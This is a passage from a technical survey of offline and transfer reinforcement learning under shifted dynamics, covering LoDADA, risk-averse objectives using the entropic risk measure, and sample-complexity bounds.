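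Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, prove a similar result for transition models with $d$ unknown parameters. Their method's total loss is at most on the order of $dH^2\sqrt K$, the same rate as without old data. The loss is lower if the old log is large and the parameters have changed little relative to how well the log covers the features. They also find that pessimism is a poor way to use the old log in this setting. The best policies before and after the change can differ a lot, so the learner gains more from accurate estimates than from staying close to what the old data support.

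Xia and colleagues treat the purely offline case, with a large log from the old environment and a small one from the new. Their method, LoDADA, works in four steps:

1. Group the next states in the new log into clusters, add the old transitions that lead to similar states and discard the rest.
2. In each cluster, train a classifier to tell old transitions from new ones, and use it to estimate how much the dynamics differ there.
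3. Keep more of the old transitions where the difference is small.
4. Train a policy with IQL, a standard offline method, giving less weight to old transitions that look unlike the new ones and keeping the policy close to the behaviour in the new log.

On simulated robots, LoDADA's aggregate score was 15.5% above the strongest earlier methods when gravity or friction changed, and 32.7% above them when the robot's body changed. The gains are uneven. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, LoDADA scored 71 against 21 for plain IQL at five times normal gravity, but 28 against 31 at twice normal gravity. None of the methods in the gravity and friction comparison optimises a worst case over transition models, so these results don't show whether transfer beats a robust policy.

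The theory behind LoDADA cannot show that the old log helps, which is the main question. Its bound on the loss starts with the error of learning from the new log alone, then adds terms for the shift and for the change in policy. The theory also assumes, without proof, that the best policy earns similar returns in both environments.

### Risk aversion as a softer worst case

A learner can be cautious without choosing an uncertainty set. The entropic risk measure replaces the average of an uncertain value $X$ by

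$$\rho_\beta(X)=-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big]$$

For next states worth 10, 5 and 0 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 8. The entropic value is 7.36 at $\beta=0.1$ and 2.29 at $\beta=1$, and it approaches 0, the worst outcome, as $\beta$ grows. The recursive version applies the measure to the next-state value at every step:

$$V(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_\beta(V(s'))\big\}$$

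This is the same formula as the penalised KL objective of Tang and colleagues, with a penalty of $\lambda=1/\beta$ per unit of divergence. An agent that is averse to bad luck in a fixed environment therefore gets the same kind of protection against changed dynamics.

Caution grows smoothly with $\beta$, but someone still has to choose $\beta$. The warehouse robot switches to the slow pace when $\beta$ reaches about 0.13.

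Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, give the first upper and lower bounds on the data this objective needs in discounted offline problems. Their algorithm runs value iteration on the estimated model and subtracts an LCB penalty for sampling error. With $x=\beta/(1-\gamma)$, it needs on the order of

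$$\frac{SC^\star}{d^\star_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2\beta^2\varepsilon^2}\big(e^x+e^{-x}-2\big)$$

records when $\varepsilon$ is small, where $C^\star$ is the clipped coefficient of Li and colleagues (2022) and $d^\star_{\min}$ is the share of time that the best policy spends in the state it visits least. The lower bound has the same form without $d^\star_{\min}$ and with $1-\gamma$ in place of its square, so the exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

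As $\beta$ goes to zero, the lower bound approaches the ordinary rate, $SC^\star/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$. At an effective horizon of 10, the bound is about 15% above that rate for the $\beta$ at which the robot slows down, and 220 times that rate for $\beta=1$. Mild risk aversion may need little extra data, but strong risk aversion over a long horizon can require far more than any log contains.

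$C^\star$ refers only to the nominal environment, not to the worst model in a set, so coverage looks easier here than for DRVI-LCB. But the upper bound also depends on rarely visited states through $d^\star_{\min}$. If the best policy spends a millionth of its time on the ramp, the upper bound rises by a factor of a million, and the lower bound doesn't show whether that increase is necessary.
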